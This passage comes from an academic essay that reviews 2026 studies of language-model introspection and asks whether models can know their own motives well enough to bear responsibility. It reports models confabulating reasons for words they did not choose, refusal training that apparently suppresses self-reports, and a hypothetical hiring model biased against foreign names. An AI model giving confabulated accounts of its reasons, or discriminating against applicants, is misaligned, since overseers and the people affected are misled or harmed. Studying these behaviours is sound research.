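The researchers next measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, and each pair learned the preferences of one new character from the same data. In each pair, one adapter was added to the late copy and the other to the early copy, and only the one on the late copy gave faithful reports. The researchers then scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting.

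Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 3, 4 and 0 for choosing and 4, 3 and 0 for reporting. To find the overlap, we multiply the matching scores, add the results, and divide by the size of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared scores:

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

If only the third part had contributed to reporting, the overlap would have been 0. Among the real adapters, it averaged 0.34 for the faithful ones and 0.08 for the others.

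These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for choosing and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reporting returned. Then they switched on only the parts that mattered most for reporting and measured how much of its effect on choosing returned. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

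This is good evidence that some accurate reports are grounded, at least in an artificial setting. But all the faithful adapters were on the late copy, so this comparison alone can't separate faithful reporting from other effects of longer training. The overlap also varied so much that it can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably classify a single one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful adapter with little overlap might be a "correct confabulator", which produces true reports through a process unconnected with its choices.

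The reports also describe a standing preference, not the cause of a particular decision, and the rejected applicant wants to know why the model rejected her in particular. A woman may know that she dislikes long commutes, and this knowledge may come from the same dislike that usually guides her choice of home. But if she took her current apartment because the agent flattered her, knowing her general preference would not tell her so.

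### Inserting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied what a model can report about its state at a particular moment by altering that state and asking the model whether it noticed. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested several of the company's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when it was asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that roughly stood for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

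When Lindsey inserted a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported detecting a thought. Inserting concepts did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. In one failure, the model started to deny noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. It could have inferred the injection by reading its own words, as an outsider could.

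These experiments establish grounding more directly than the experiments on hidden preferences do, because the researcher changes the state and the report changes with it. Lindsey also requires that the model represent its state as a state before reporting it, which is much the same as second-order computation. He says his evidence that models do this is only indirect. A model could say "bread" only because the insertion made that word more likely, but to answer yes when asked whether it detects a thought, it must in some way register that something has happened.

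Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on responsibility. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Then he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident. But when he inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Inserting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against a record of what it had been about to say.

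### Noticing that something is unusual

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models often detected an insertion without identifying the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in up to 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

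Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. They were much rarer at many layers if the researchers stopped the insertion before the model began to answer. Stopping it early had little effect on whether the model noticed the insertion. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is, and that the continuing insertion sometimes pushes it towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then invent an explanation.

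Even Qwen's reports of noticing a thought are less reliable than they look. In one setting, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected a thought, so a tendency to say yes under the insertion does not explain the whole effect.

Singh and colleagues ask whether models detect a change to their activations or just that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labeled these trials as injections. When the models could also choose the prompt as the source, neither reliably distinguished these trials from real injections. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

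This result makes it hard to say that these models track interventions on their activations as interventions. But it doesn't show that they lack access to their states. A woman can know which tune is in her head even if she doesn't know whether she heard it in a shop or just thought of it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from.

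They also think that passing their test would not establish second-order computation. An engineer could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too large. The rule would be grounded and reliable, but it would not represent anything about the network's state, just as a smoke alarm does not represent itself as detecting smoke. To distinguish such a rule from self-monitoring, researchers have to examine how the model produces its answer.

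### How models detect an insertion

Lindsey and several co-authors attempted this in a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026). They found that Gemma 3 27B contains features that make it answer "no" by default. Inserting a concept activates many other features, which together suppress these default "no" features. When the researchers reset the suppressed features to their normal level, the model detected 10% of insertions instead of nearly 40%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

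The mechanism developed during the later stages of training. Before that, the model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of cases, whether or not there was one. Another model became able to tell whether a thought was present when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only on good answers.

Some of this training may also hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. So a model's denial that it notices anything is weak evidence that it lacks access to the state.

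The mechanism is more complicated than a general tendency to say yes. But many features that together suppress a default "no" could still work as a complex alarm, which goes off without representing what triggered it. The finding therefore does not show whether the model represents its own state.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) used a task that a model could not do merely by detecting that something had changed. The researchers inserted a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model where the change was. They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own words as a clue. Three small models from different families found the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers had selected concepts that worked well.

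One small group of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, influenced whether the model reported a change, and another small group influenced which place it named. When the researchers reset the first group, the model tended to report no change even if the second group still had information about the place.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They argue that a system that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting if its report depends on the change, the route from the change to the report is internal, and the report does not simply translate the change into words. This definition is reasonable, but it requires less than Singh and colleagues do. It would count a system as introspecting even if the system could report nothing about itself except where somebody had interfered with it.

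In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the location of a change in a model's activations can be very easy to recover. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of its initial training, the model was right 90% of the time.

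In untrained networks with random weights, a classifier could identify the sentence 32% of the time, compared with about 12% without any alteration. A strong change apparently leaves a trace that the network's structure carries forward. The trained model had learned to report something about its activations, but Rubin and colleagues point out that reporting such an obvious trace need not involve any wider access to its own reasoning.

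### What responsibility requires

No model in the insertion experiments was asked why it did something. The envious manager could notice a tune in her head and still have no idea why she dismissed her rival. An ability to detect unusual states may be particularly unhelpful for finding motives, because motives are often habitual. The hiring model's bias is present whenever it reads a foreign name, so the model would have nothing unusual to detect.

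The experiment with the unrelated word is more relevant, because a responsible agent has to be able to treat an act as its own. Opus 4.1 could often tell its own words from ones someone else had supplied. But Lindsey could make it accept a word he had chosen, much as Johansson and Hall got people to defend choices they had not made. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, feeling that you meant to do something is not enough to make the act your own, since Judith might feel that way when she acts on her implanted urge.

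Second-order computation in the strong sense is too strict a requirement for moral responsibility, because it is not clear that people have it. Some philosophers think people know their own minds through an inner sense that monitors their thoughts. Peter Carruthers argues instead that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Alex Byrne thinks that someone can find out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining, without looking inwards. If either is right, people can know their own minds without the kind of monitor that Singh and colleagues are looking for, and the lack of one would be an odd reason to stop blaming the manager.

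She does need to be able to think "I was envious" and to recognize that this thought is about her own motive. The thought represents her envy as a mental state, but she could reach it from the same evidence a colleague would use.

For the same reason, responsibility does not seem to require privileged access to one's motives. Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models predicted their own behaviour no better than a trained outsider did, but we would not excuse a person because her colleagues understood her as well as she understood herself. Privileged access matters more for deciding whom to ask. If the hiring model could accurately report something about its decisions that an auditor could not discover, the applicant would have a reason to question the model as well as the auditor.

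Grounding is more plausibly necessary. If responsible agents must be able to know their reasons, an explanation that is right only by luck is not enough. Grounding also matters for responding to blame. If the hiring model apologises for holding names against people and promises to stop, its later account of itself should depend on whether it has stopped. With the line in its instructions, it would give the same account either way.

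But part of the connection can lie outside the agent. When the manager learns about her envy from her record, her account still depends on how she has behaved. If she had treated her rival fairly, the record would have been different and so would her conclusion. A machine could meet the same standard by examining its past decisions, provided it recognised them as its own and could change how it made the next one.

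Researchers could test this by training two copies of the hiring model, one to penalise gaps in employment and the other to penalise foreign names. Both would reject the applicant. If the copies gave the same explanation, at least one would be wrong. The researchers could then show each copy its earlier decisions on other files, ask again, and check whether it now named the feature it was trained to penalise. They would also have to give each copy the next application to find out whether it could act on what it had learned.
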